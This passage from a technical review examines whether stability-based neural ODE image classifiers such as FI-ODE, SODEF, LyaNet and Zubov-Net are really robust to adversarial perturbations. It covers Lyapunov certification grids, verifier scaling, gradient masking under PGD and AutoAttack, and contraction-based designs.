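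Like the proof for the Segway, Huang and colleagues' proof relies on checking a grid of boundary states. Each grid point is a list of probabilities that are multiples of 1/N, with the entry for y equal to the largest other entry. With three classes and N = 6, the grid for the first class has only three points: (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Huang and colleagues prove that every boundary state is within 1/N of some grid point in each coordinate. For ten classes and N = 40, the grid has 41.3 million points.

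Between grid points the rate can change, which requires an additional margin. A state can be as far as √10/N from the nearest grid point, so a rough calculation with the same constants gives an extra margin of √2 · √10/N. This is 0.22 for N = 20 and 0.11 for N = 40. The coarser grid thus more than doubles the rate of decrease that the attack alone would require, and the results show the effect:

| Bound between grid points | N | Grid points | Time, seconds | Certified CIFAR-10 images, % |
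|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 20 | 367,000 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Lipschitz constant | 30 | 5.5 million | 1.37 | 27.40 |
| Lipschitz constant | 40 | 41.3 million | 2.8 | 33.46 |
| CROWN | 40 | 41.3 million | 240 | 42.27 |

CROWN is a verifier that bounds a network's output above and below by linear functions of its input. It computes a separate bound for each neighbourhood from the network's weights, and these bounds are tighter than one constant for the whole network. CROWN could not handle the projection that keeps the entries valid probabilities, so Huang and colleagues derived interval bounds for that step.

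The times are evidently per image, since the image is part of the equation and the whole boundary must be checked again for each one. All of this applies to the exact flow. A solver whose steps are too large could still move the state across a boundary that the exact flow never crosses.

### What the proofs certify

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Huang and colleagues compared FI-ODE with a monotone deep equilibrium model certified through its Lipschitz constant. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

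| Data and L2 limit | Network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | Monotone model | 95.60 | 94.42 | 83.09 |
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | FI-ODE | 99.35 | 99.09 | 95.75 |
| Handwritten digits, 0.2 | Monotone model | 95.60 | 93.09 | 50.56 |
| Handwritten digits, 0.2 | FI-ODE | 99.35 | 98.83 | 81.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | Monotone model | 66.66 | 50.51 | below 7.37 |
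| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | FI-ODE | 78.34 | 67.45 | 42.27 |

FI-ODE's accuracy under attack was measured with AutoAttack, and the monotone model's with PGD. For about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images, AutoAttack found no adversarial input but the proof of robustness also failed, so FI-ODE's true robust accuracy is between 42% and 67%. On digits at a perturbation limit of 0.1, the semialgebraic method for monotone models did better than FI-ODE, but it was too slow to test on more than 100 images.

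The CIFAR-10 limit, an L2 perturbation of 0.141, is small. Spread evenly over an image, it changes each value by about two-thirds of one brightness step. It is less than a third of the usual L2 limit and about a twelfth of the largest L2 perturbation an attacker can make when each value may change by up to 8/255. Clean accuracy is also more than ten points below that of the neural ODEs that Luo and colleagues trained without such restrictions.

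Huang and colleagues also trained versions without some of the components, and these separate the contribution of the Lyapunov condition from that of the Lipschitz bound:

| Version, CIFAR-10 at 0.141 | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Lyapunov training | 69.05 | 56.94 | 16.81 |
| LyaNet training with sampling near the boundary, no Lipschitz restriction | 82.83 | 74.81 | 0 |
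| LyaNet training with Lipschitz restriction | 73.15 | 64.87 | 41.43 |
| Full FI-ODE | 78.34 | 67.45 | 42.27 |

The version without the Lipschitz restriction did best on both clean and attacked images, but the method could not certify any of them. It may well be the most robust of the four networks, but it could not reach the required margin because nothing limited how strongly the image affects the velocity. Lyapunov training also matters, since it adds 25 points of certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is proven, so a stronger attack cannot lower it, which makes this gain some of the clearest evidence that a Lyapunov condition can contribute to robustness.

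It is less clear that the differential equation helped, because FI-ODE outperformed other networks based on differential equations or equilibria, but not certified classifiers in general. The limit of 0.141 is 36/255, the usual test for networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound. Trockman and Kolter, whose orthogonal layers FI-ODE uses, had already certified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images at this limit in 2021 with an ordinary feedforward network. Their proof needs only one evaluation of the network, because the answer cannot change if the gap between the two highest scores exceeds √2 times the perturbation size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had certified about 60% at a larger limit, 0.25, in 2019 with random smoothing, though their guarantee holds only with high probability.

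### How many dimensions can a verifier cover?

Control engineers face the same problem when they train a network to be a Lyapunov function for a robot or vehicle, because a single unchecked state can invalidate the proof. Their verifiers have improved and give a fair idea of how large a hidden state anyone can check.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train a controller and a Lyapunov function V together for systems with disturbances of limited size, in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*. The disturbance acts on the state's velocity, as a changed image does in LyaNet, and the condition on V again includes a margin for the worst case. They do not require V to decrease inside a small ball around the equilibrium, where a disturbance can overpower the controller. They then prove that the state ends up near the equilibrium, which would be enough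 for a classifier.

The verifier divides the state space into boxes. For each box, it evaluates the condition at the centre and subtracts the most that the value could change between the centre and a corner. If the result is positive, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise, the verifier cuts the box in half and repeats the check on each half.

With only a Lipschitz constant, the uncertainty in a box is proportional to its width. A bound on the second derivative makes the uncertainty proportional to the square of the width, once the verifier has accounted for the slope at the centre, so larger boxes can pass. Wei and colleagues prove worst-case limits on the number of boxes for both cases. For a unit cube, a tolerance of 0.01 and derivative bounds of 1, the limits are of the order of:

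| Dimensions | Lipschitz constant only | With second-derivative bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ |

The better bound halves the exponent, but the growth is still exponential. In practice most boxes pass early, and the measured times are far better than these limits suggest. On one consumer graphics card, with a two-layer network for V, Wei and colleagues verified the decrease condition in these times:

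| System | State dimensions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 seconds |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 seconds |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 13 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours |

dReal, a widely used solver that proves or refutes statements about real numbers, had not finished the quadrotor after 6 hours or the robot arm after 12. The other conditions are much easier. Checking that V is positive away from the equilibrium took 9 seconds for the robot arm, so a design that makes V positive by construction would save almost nothing. A smaller Lipschitz constant helps more: halving the bound on V cut the decrease check for the arm to 5.1 hours.

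Other verifiers use the network's structure. *Hyperlyve* (2026) is designed for Lyapunov functions that are shallow ReLU networks, in systems with any smooth dynamics. Each hidden unit switches on or off across a flat boundary, and between these boundaries the Lyapunov function V is linear, so its gradient is constant. The method is sound and complete, meaning that it accepts every true Lyapunov function and nothing else. A later paper on the same approach, *Hyperlyve* (2026), extends exact certification to deep networks.

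The number of pieces can still grow quickly with dimension. A single layer of 64 units can divide a plane into at most 2,081 pieces, but a ten-dimensional space into about 184 billion. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) verifies learned regions with a solver of the same general type as dReal and leaves high-dimensional systems to future work.

FI-ODE's ten-class boundary is about as large as the biggest of these problems. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 have nine degrees of freedom, and requiring a tie removes one more, so the boundary has eight dimensions. FI-ODE could cover it in seconds or minutes because its orthogonal layers keep the velocity from changing quickly between grid points. This approach would not work for CIFAR-100, because a grid with N = 40 would have more than 10³⁰ points.

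LyaDEQ's features have 64 dimensions, and ASODE's state for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Wei and colleagues' verification time rose 68-fold between the six-dimensional quadrotor and the eight-dimensional arm. If two more dimensions increased it by the same factor, verifying a ten-dimensional system would take almost four weeks. This is only a rough guide, because the quadrotor and the arm differ in more than dimension.

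## Do the reported gains survive stronger attacks?

Most of the reported gains do not survive stronger attacks. The image classifiers with the highest reported robust accuracy have no proof of robustness, so the evidence for them comes from attacks that failed. A stronger attack may find adversarial inputs that a weaker one missed, so accuracy under any single attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. For stable networks, that limit has often been far above the true accuracy.

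### How gradients can mislead an attack

PGD follows the network's gradients, so gradient masking can defeat it.

Suppose a classifier computes a score between 0 and 1 and answers "B" when the score is above 0.5. If it first rounds the score to the nearest tenth, the slope is zero almost everywhere and PGD gets no direction from it. But the decision boundary has just moved from 0.5 to 0.55, and an attacker who tries different inputs will find it.

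Rounding can also make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish. Once the correct class's score exceeds all others by more than about 104, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other classes' probabilities to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, avoids this by using the difference between scores instead of probabilities.

One sign of gradient masking is that a single-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Another is that an attack that uses no gradients, or one prepared on a different network, beats an attack that uses the defended network's own gradients, even though an attacker who knows more should not do worse.

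An attack can also simply be too weak, as those in the LyaDEQ tests probably were, and undefended networks then survive it too.

### A stable block that PGD could not break

The clearest case comes from researchers who built a stable network and then broke it themselves. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, a different team from the one behind FI-ODE, designed a block with two hidden states, x and z, that drive each other:

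dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz)

where σ is an increasing activation function and γ is a small damping constant. Without σ and γ, the squared length of the combined state changes at the rate

2(−x · Wᵀz + z · Wx) = 0

because the two products are equal. The same holds for the difference between two trajectories, so a perturbation neither grows nor shrinks. This is the weakest kind of stability, the kind that motionless dynamics also have.

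The stability proof assumes a positive γ, but the experiments set γ to zero by default, which removes the damping. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect perturbations to shrink. With a saturating activation such as tanh, nearby states can even drift apart, because they circle the origin at different rates.

The results under PGD were still impressive. Huang and colleagues replaced only the first layer of a 10-layer residual network with their block and trained the network on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, it scored 91.57% on clean images and 62.35% under 20 steps of PGD, with perturbations limited to 0.031 (about 8/255). The same residual network without the block, trained adversarially with TRADES, scored 76.29% on clean images and 45.24% under attack. Replacing every layer with stable blocks slightly lowered accuracy under attack, to 61.62%.

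The first sign that the gains might not hold came from running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell by only half a point, to 44.70%, but the fully stable network's fell from 61.62% to 24.25%. Twenty steps had been far too few to find the fully stable network's adversarial inputs.

Huang and colleagues then changed the solver, using a larger residual network as the base. DOPRI5 adapts its step length to an error tolerance, while Euler's method and the fourth-order method RK4 each took one fixed step of length 1. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

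| Network | Solver | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable block | Euler | 94.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Stable block | RK4 | 92.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Stable block | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22 | 71.20 | 63.20 |
| Stable block | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32 | 63.87 | 46.20 |
| Plain neural ODE | Euler | 87.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain neural ODE | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.41 | 42.69 | 13.14 |
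| Plain neural ODE | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 87.54 | 36.19 | 7.75 |

The stable block uses the same equations with any solver. If stability had produced the robustness, some of it should therefore have remained with a fixed-step solver, but none did. The plain neural ODE, which has no stability constraint, also appeared fairly robust with the adaptive solver.

### How an adaptive step disturbs the gradient

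DOPRI5 computes each step at two levels of accuracy and uses the difference between the results to estimate the error. If the estimate is too large, it retries with a shorter step. Otherwise it accepts the step and uses the error to set the length of the next one, roughly doubling the length if the error is 1/32 of the tolerance. The step lengths therefore change as the attacker changes the image. In one of Huang and colleagues' runs, the solver covered the interval from 0 to 1 in two steps, and the point between them moved from 0.262 at the start of the attack to 0.244 after 1,000 iterations.

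A gradient that treats the solver's step lengths as fixed can have the wrong sign when those lengths depend on the input. For dx/dt = −x, two Euler steps of lengths s and 1 − s multiply the starting state by s(1 − s), which is 0.193 for s = 0.262 and 0.184 for s = 0.244. If an attacker raises the starting state from 1 to 1.03 and this moves s from 0.262 to 0.244, the gradient predicts that the output will rise by 0.006, but it falls by 0.003. PGD under an L-infinity limit uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so in this example it would move the input in the wrong direction.

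DOPRI5 is much more accurate than Euler's method, so moving a step usually changes the output less. But a slight change in the image may also make the solver add or reject a step. The output then jumps, and the gradient does not include that jump.

The solver experiment has two weaknesses. Huang and colleagues trained a separate network for each solver, so the weights differed too. A single step of length 1 also makes the differential equation close to an ordinary layer. Reducing the tolerance a hundredfold lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD by only seven points. If moving steps fully explained the apparent robustness, a much stricter tolerance should have removed more of it.

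Attacks that depend less on this gradient settle the matter. SPSA makes small random changes to an image and estimates a useful direction from how the scores respond, without computing gradients. Huang and colleagues used it and the CW attack on the smaller networks, with these results in per cent:

| Network | PGD, 20 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable block in the first layer | 62.35 | 0 | 11.68 |
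| Stable blocks throughout | 61.62 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| Residual network with TRADES | 45.24 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

SPSA is the weakest of the three attacks on the adversarially trained network, as expected, since it estimates the gradient instead of computing it. But it does far more damage than PGD to the stable networks. Whatever the exact cause, most images had adversarial inputs that PGD failed to find.

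### SODEF's sudden jump

Kang and colleagues tested SODEF, the network that treats the features of each training image as an equilibrium, with AutoAttack as well as PGD. AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD (PGD with an automatically adjusted step size) with FAB, which also uses gradients, and Square, which does not. The network counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. On CIFAR-100, with an L2 limit of 0.5, SODEF's accuracy fell from 88.10% on clean images to 79.10% under AutoAttack. A plain neural ODE kept 1.33% accuracy under the same attack, and the network without any ODE kept none.

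The result depended strangely on the integration time T. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with APGD using the cross-entropy loss.

| T | APGD | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.20 | 84.67 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 21.05 | 87.05 | 4.87 |
| 6 | 23.67 | 87.20 | 4.33 |
| 7 | 69.67 | 86.90 | 30.66 |
| 8 | 85.33 | 86.33 | 78.80 |
| 10 | 86.88 | 86.75 | 79.10 |

Kang and colleagues use the theory to explain the improvement, arguing that less of the perturbation remains the longer the dynamics run. But a perturbation that shrinks as e^(−t) becomes 148 times smaller between T = 1 and T = 6, where accuracy rose by only two points, and another seven times smaller between T = 6 and T = 8, where accuracy rose by 74 points. Steady contraction would not normally produce such an abrupt change.

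Gradient masking could explain the jump. The attacker's gradient passes through the same contracting dynamics as the perturbation and shrinks with it. The attack uses only the gradient's direction, so it still works until numerical errors outweigh what remains of the gradient and make the direction useless. If those errors were about 0.001 of the original gradient, for example, a gradient that shrinks as e^(−t) would fall below them at T = 7, in the middle of the jump. Nobody has measured the errors in SODEF, so this is only a possible explanation, but it fits the timing better than contraction alone.

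The Square results support this. They barely change as T grows, so the improvement appears almost entirely under attacks that use gradients. Square does little damage on CIFAR-100 at any T, but it also leaves the undefended network with 84.52% accuracy, even though that network's true robustness is zero. Square is therefore too weak at this perturbation limit to confirm that a network is robust.

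The sign is clearer on CIFAR-10. Increasing the integration time T from 5 to 10 made APGD, which uses gradients, weaker than Square, which does not. At T = 5, SODEF's accuracy was 8.59% under APGD and 80.30% under Square. At T = 10, it was 92.67% under APGD and 85.55% under Square.

The reported 79.10% also fits poorly with the results for the individual attacks. At T = 10 on CIFAR-100, the four attacks lower accuracy by 1.2, 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 points. Even if no two attacks fooled the network on the same image, together they could lower accuracy by only 6.3 points, to 81.8%. The tests probably used different images or different random settings.

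### What happened to 55.59%?

SODEF's best-known result, 55.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, comes from a network with T = 5. Under AutoAttack, with the same pretrained feature extractor and the same T, accuracy was 3.34%. The attacks' different limits, 0.1 in the L-infinity norm for PGD and 0.5 in the L2 norm for AutoAttack, do not explain the gap. Even if the 0.1 refers to normalised pixel values, which would make it about 0.02 on the usual scale, PGD could make a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.1, more than twice AutoAttack's limit.

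A more likely explanation is that PGD's steps were too large for it to search well. According to the supplement, it took 20 steps of size 0.1, which was also the limit on the total change to each pixel value. Apart from clipping, it could therefore only leave each value unchanged or move it to one end of the allowed range. This attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 3.09% but did not defeat SODEF.

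Kang and colleagues themselves found another sign of masking. SODEF's accuracy fell from 55.59% to 34% on adversarial images made by attacking an ordinary residual network. They acknowledge that masking may be the reason, citing the work on adaptive solvers, but argue that 34% is still far above the accuracy other neural ODEs keep under a direct attack. That is true for PGD, but little of the advantage remains under AutoAttack at the same T.

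They also offer two experiments as a defence. In the first, they directly attacked the simplified SODEF, which has linear dynamics, and its accuracy fell to 29.2%. Adversarial images made on two networks without an ODE lowered its accuracy only to 43.9% and 51.3%. They conclude that the ODE does not mask the gradient, because the direct attack was more effective. This is reasonable for the linear network, but the nonlinear network, which produced the headline result, had failed the same test.

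In the second experiment, they replaced the adaptive solver with other methods, including Euler's method with steps of 0.05. Accuracy stayed between 68% and 71%, instead of collapsing as it had for the skew-symmetric block. This is evidence that the robustness did not come from the adaptive solver, but they tested only against the single-step fast gradient sign method, not PGD or AutoAttack.

### SODEF on top of adversarial training

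Kang and colleagues also attached SODEF to a network that others had trained with TRADES. They froze all of this network except its last layer and trained only the part they had added. The table gives the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255 in the L-infinity norm.

| Attack | TRADES | TRADES with SODEF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48 | 85.18 |
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 56.08 | 70.90 |
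| APGD, loss based on score differences | 53.70 | 64.15 |
| FAB | 54.18 | 82.92 |
| Square | 59.12 | 62.21 |
| AutoAttack | 53.69 | 57.76 |

SODEF raised accuracy under AutoAttack by four points, and by eight, from 59.42% to 67.75%, when perturbations were limited to an L2 norm of 0.5. But adding SODEF turned Square from the weakest of the four attacks into the strongest. Accuracy rose by only three points under Square, which does not use gradients, compared with 10 to 29 points under the three attacks that do.

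Croce and colleagues retested this combination using the published code and weights. The original evaluation had attacked SODEF directly and had also tested it on images that AutoAttack generated against the TRADES network. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the network already misclassifies it or if the attack fails. AutoAttack fooled the TRADES network on only about 32% of the images, so roughly two-thirds of the images transferred to SODEF were unperturbed.

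Croce and colleagues instead ran 100 steps of APGD against the TRADES network for every image, with three different loss functions, and kept the perturbations even when they failed to fool it. They then gave these images to SODEF. A perturbation that brings an image close to TRADES's decision boundary may push it across SODEF's. The results, in per cent, are for 1,000 test images:

| Limit | TRADES alone | SODEF, transferred AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred APGD |
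|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 53.9 | 60.9 | 52.2 |
| L2, 0.5 | 59.1 | 66.8 | 58.2 |

The entire gain disappeared. Croce and colleagues conclude that SODEF weakens the network it is meant to protect, but the difference at 8/255 is only 17 images out of 1,000, which could be chance. It is safer to conclude that SODEF doubled the inference time without measurably improving robustness. The attack did not use SODEF's gradients, so an attack designed for the whole network might lower its accuracy further.

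Croce and colleagues tested nine defences that adapt or iterate during inference and found that the reported robustness of all nine was too high. SODEF's overestimate, about six points, was among the smaller ones. Another defence based on control theory, which adds corrections to each layer's output to keep the hidden state on a normal path, did much worse. Its designers had reported about 50% accuracy against perturbations limited to only 2/255. In their own version of the defence, Croce and colleagues measured 34.5% when they prepared the attack on the undefended network, and 5.6% when the attack took the corrections into account.

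The retest did not include the CIFAR-100 network with 79.10% accuracy. A simple check would be to attack the version with T = 5, on which gradient attacks work, and then test the version with T = 10 on all the resulting images, including those that failed to fool the first version. If accuracy stayed near 79%, the case for SODEF would be much stronger.

### LyaNet's gain over an undefended network

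Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues tested LyaNet with 10 steps of PGD, each of size 2/255. They report error rates, converted here to percentage accuracy. FashionMNIST is a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Data | Network | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 127/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Residual network | 91.83 | 15.45 | 66.31 |
| FashionMNIST | Plain neural ODE | 91.34 | 22.10 | 70.15 |
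| FashionMNIST | LyaNet | 92.10 | 53.67 | 74.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Residual network | 80.27 | 23.56 | 59.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain neural ODE | 81.50 | 24.30 | 61.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | LyaNet | 82.78 | 41.03 | 61.75 |

LyaNet gained 17 points over the plain neural ODE on CIFAR-10 and 32 on FashionMNIST under the L-infinity attack, but less than one point on CIFAR-10 under the L2 attack. The robustness theorem applies to either norm, up to a constant, so it does not explain this difference.

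The undefended networks also did suspiciously well. An ordinary residual network kept almost 60% accuracy under the L2 attack, whereas AutoAttack, at nearly the same L2 limit, reduced Kang and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-100 network to zero. CIFAR-100 is harder, but that hardly explains a gap of almost 60 points.

LyaNet showed little sign of a benefit on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy was 8.92% under the L-infinity attack, compared with 7.23% for the plain neural ODE. LyaNet's published clean and L-infinity results are identical to the residual network's to two decimal places. This may be a copying error, in which case LyaNet's actual accuracy on this dataset is unknown. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the larger hidden state, which has 100 dimensions instead of ten.

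### A comparison in which undefended networks survive

Luo and colleagues provide the most useful single comparison because they tested all the main stable neural ODEs under the same attacks, with an undefended residual network as a control. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with perturbations of 8/255 except in the last column. FGSM is the single-step fast gradient sign method, and Jitter is another iterative attack.

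| Network | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Jitter | Jitter, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 39.66 | 52.48 | 50.43 | 18.30 | 6.90 |
| Plain neural ODE | 40.95 | 52.79 | 50.01 | 18.32 | 7.02 |
| Projection | 45.05 | 57.17 | 55.27 | 26.24 | 16.81 |
| SODEF | 47.54 | 57.36 | 55.42 | 29.95 | 20.02 |
| LyaNet | 49.30 | 55.23 | 53.08 | 30.28 | 20.55 |
| FxTS-Net | 49.79 | 56.36 | 54.20 | 31.81 | 22.14 |
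| Zubov-Net | 56.83 | 59.94 | 58.03 | 44.87 | 37.78 |

An undefended residual network should not keep 52.48% accuracy under PGD at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Its accuracy is lower under FGSM, which takes one step, than under PGD, which takes ten. Doubling the limit to 16/255 lowers its accuracy under PGD by only half a point, and LyaDEQ's accuracy changes similarly little. Jitter, also with ten steps, reduces the network's accuracy to 18.30%. PGD evidently failed to find many of the adversarial inputs, even though this network has no differential equation to mask its gradients.

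The PGD results therefore provide little evidence about any of the defences. LyaNet's lead over the residual network, for instance, was 17 points in its own paper and less than three here, although both tests used 10 steps at 8/255. Under Jitter, which is more informative, every stable network scores at least eight points higher than the undefended ones, and Zubov-Net leads them by 27. On CIFAR-100, the leads under Jitter are much smaller, from 0.4 points for SODEF to 9 for Zubov-Net.

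The adaptive solver is probably not the main reason for Zubov-Net's results. Luo and colleagues also trained it with fixed Euler steps of length 0.1, and its accuracy under PGD was 57.89%, only two points lower than with the adaptive solver. (The table's headings for PGD and a similar attack, BIM, seem to be swapped, because its entries for the standard model are the reverse of those in the main results.) The same test removed all of the skew-symmetric block's robustness, but in that case the solver took a single step.

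### AutoAttack removes most of the advantage

Luo and colleagues ran three stronger attacks with perturbations of up to 16/255, twice the customary limit. The VNI attack generates its images using other networks, here a plain neural ODE and a residual network. The adversarially trained networks in the comparison used three standard methods, including TRADES, and the table gives their best score on each test, in per cent.

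| Network | Clean | VNI | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 90.03 | 19.70 | 16.89 | 3.31 |
| LyaNet | 88.34 | 22.87 | 16.15 | 4.32 |
| Zubov-Net | 91.29 | 23.11 | 24.91 | 6.84 |
| Best adversarially trained score | 87.90 | 57.11 | 45.33 | 25.13 |
| Zubov-Net with TRADES | 88.81 | 58.43 | 47.24 | 25.81 |

At the same perturbation limit, Zubov-Net's accuracy was 59.37% under PGD and 57.81% under APGD. It falls to 6.84% under AutoAttack, which includes longer and more varied runs of APGD. Square and VNI do not use Zubov-Net's gradients, yet accuracy under each is less than half of that under PGD. These are the usual signs of gradient masking, although weak settings for PGD and APGD must account for part of the gap.

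Zubov-Net's classifier could itself hide useful gradients from an attacker. It predicts the class with the smallest W, and since W = 1 − e^(−V), the gradient of W is e^(−V) times the gradient of V. If V for a rival class is 17, that factor is about 0.00000004. The attacker can still work out how to move the state away from the correct class's centre, but gets almost no information about how to move it towards the rival class. This flatness, which also made a different scaling necessary in the separation loss, may hinder attacks.

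Zubov-Net did best of the three stable networks under every attack in the table, so its design may contribute a little real robustness. The comparison has no AutoAttack result for an undefended network, so it is unclear how much of the 6.84% is due to the defence. It also has no AutoAttack results for the stable networks at 8/255. Zubov-Net's robust accuracy at that perturbation size cannot exceed the 44.87% it kept under Jitter, far below the 75.28% of the best model in Bunzel's data.

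Croce and colleagues explain that RobustBench, a public ranking that would allow a direct comparison of defences, excludes several kinds of model whose robustness standard attacks may not measure reliably. These include models with zero gradients and models that run an optimisation during inference. They place SODEF among the defences that need special evaluation because it computes its output iteratively. A high AutoAttack score is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for such a network than for an ordinary adversarially trained one.

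The results give only weak support to Luo and colleagues' argument that stability and adversarial training provide different kinds of robustness and reinforce each other. Combining Zubov-Net with TRADES gave the best result, but under AutoAttack it was only 0.7 points better than the best network without Zubov-Net. Adversarial training contributed 19 points to the combination, so it provides nearly all the protection. With 10,000 test images, chance alone could produce a difference of 0.7 points. However, there were also gains of 1.3 points under VNI and 1.9 under Square, which suggest that the benefit is small but perhaps real.

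### Random noise is a fairer test of stability

Gradient masking cannot protect a network against random noise, because the noise is generated without using gradients. Luo and colleagues altered test images in eight ways, including Gaussian noise, motion blur and changes in brightness. The table gives the average percentage accuracy across all eight.

| Network | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
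|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 83.14 | 73.67 | 28.12 | 29.32 |
| Plain neural ODE | 83.30 | 74.38 | 28.62 | 29.85 |
| Projection | 85.10 | 76.21 | 31.25 | 32.36 |
| SODEF | 86.00 | 77.48 | 32.08 | 32.84 |
| LyaNet | 85.02 | 75.83 | 29.76 | 30.92 |
| FxTS-Net | 85.24 | 76.66 | 30.78 | 30.96 |
| Zubov-Net | 86.24 | 78.59 | 33.66 | 33.23 |

Every stable network beats the plain neural ODE on every dataset, by a modest one to five points. On CIFAR-10, LyaNet and FxTS-Net are about three points less accurate than the plain neural ODE on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones, so better overall accuracy cannot explain the improvement.

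SODEF comes second on all four datasets, even though its gains under attack have held up poorly. The two findings are compatible because random noise rarely points in the most damaging direction. A network can therefore tolerate most small changes and still have an adversarial input close to almost every image.

Testing Zubov-Net without the losses that shape and align its regions of attraction helps to separate the effect of these stability losses from that of its new classifier. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy under five corruptions is 71.4% for the plain neural ODE, 72.9% for Zubov-Net with only its classification losses, and 75.2% for the full network. Under five attacks at 8/255, the corresponding averages are 44.9%, 56.1% and 58.9%. The stability losses add between two and three points in both cases. The classifier adds 1.5 points against corruptions and 11 against attacks, or about 40%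 and 80% of the total gains. One would expect this difference if much of the classifier's apparent protection came from hiding gradients.

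## Is convergence to an equilibrium the right kind of stability to ask for?

An attack on a classifier fails if the clean and perturbed states are on the same side of the decision boundary when the network stops at time T, so neither state needs to have converged to an equilibrium. Researchers have therefore tried three other properties. Contraction limits the distance between any two trajectories. Finite-time Lyapunov exponents measure how much the dynamics stretch small displacements before the network stops. Energy conservation keeps the state moving so it doesn't settle. Each addresses a weakness of equilibrium methods, but none keeps the classes apart by itself.

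### Contraction and the logarithmic norm

Let δ be the difference between two trajectories of the same system. If δ is small, it changes at the rate Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, so its squared length changes at the rate 2δ · Jδ. Only the symmetric part of J, which is (J + Jᵀ)/2, contributes to this product. The product δ · Jδ is therefore at most |δ|² times the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part. This eigenvalue is the logarithmic norm of J. If it is at most μ at every state, then

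|δ(t)| ≤ e^(μt)|δ(0)|

The bound also holds for large δ, because we can then replace J with its average along the line between the two states. If μ is negative, the system is contracting, and all trajectories approach each other exponentially.

The logarithmic norm can detect growth that eigenvalues miss. The matrix [[−1, 5], [0, −1]], which diagonal dominance ruled out for SODEF, has a logarithmic norm of 1.5 even though both its eigenvalues are −1. The logarithmic norm also works when the dynamics change with time. In the rotating example that complicated ASODE's eigenvalue test, it is always 0.5, while the eigenvalues always have a real part of −0.25. The trajectory grows as e^(t/2), the fastest growth that a logarithmic norm of 0.5 allows.

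Contraction could also improve robustness certificates. The certificate for a trained Zubov-Net contains the factor e^(L_f T), which bounds the distance between trajectories as if every difference in their velocities pushed them apart. Using the logarithmic norm μ would replace this factor with e^(μT). For dh/dt = −5h and T = 1, that reduces it from 148 to 0.007.

Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, built contraction into the network. Their velocity is

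dh/dt = (R − γI)∇H(h)

where H is a learned convex energy and R is a fixed matrix with Rᵀ = −R. The R term moves the state along a level set of H, and the damping term −γ∇H moves it downhill. If H curves equally in all directions, any positive γ makes the system contract. If the curvature varies between c₁ and c₂, the R term can push trajectories apart, and contraction requires

γ > |R| · α/√(1 − α²), with α = (c₂ − c₁)/(c₂ + c₁)

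Training changes the curvatures, so Zakwan and colleagues recalculate γ after each weight update.

The required damping can be large. In the image experiments, c₁ is 0.0004 and |R| is 1, so the damping γ has to exceed 25 if c₂ is about 1. The networks take Euler steps of length 0.1, and with that much damping, one step would multiply a displacement in the most curved direction by about −1.5. The displacement would therefore grow in the computed network even though it would shrink under the exact flow, so the theorem does not automatically cover the network as implemented.

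On a toy task with three training points per class, the contracting network classified every point correctly for perturbations of up to 0.7, compared with 0.21 for a plain neural ODE. Zakwan and colleagues added random noise to test images of handwritten digits. The table gives percentage accuracy for networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers under Gaussian noise of variance 0.05.

| Network | Clean: 4 layers | 8 | 12 | Noisy: 4 layers | 8 | 12 |
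|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 97.01 | 97.28 | 96.86 | 63.00 | 32.99 | 39.13 |
| Hamiltonian network without damping | 94.60 | 95.17 | 95.23 | 31.12 | 60.80 | 26.79 |
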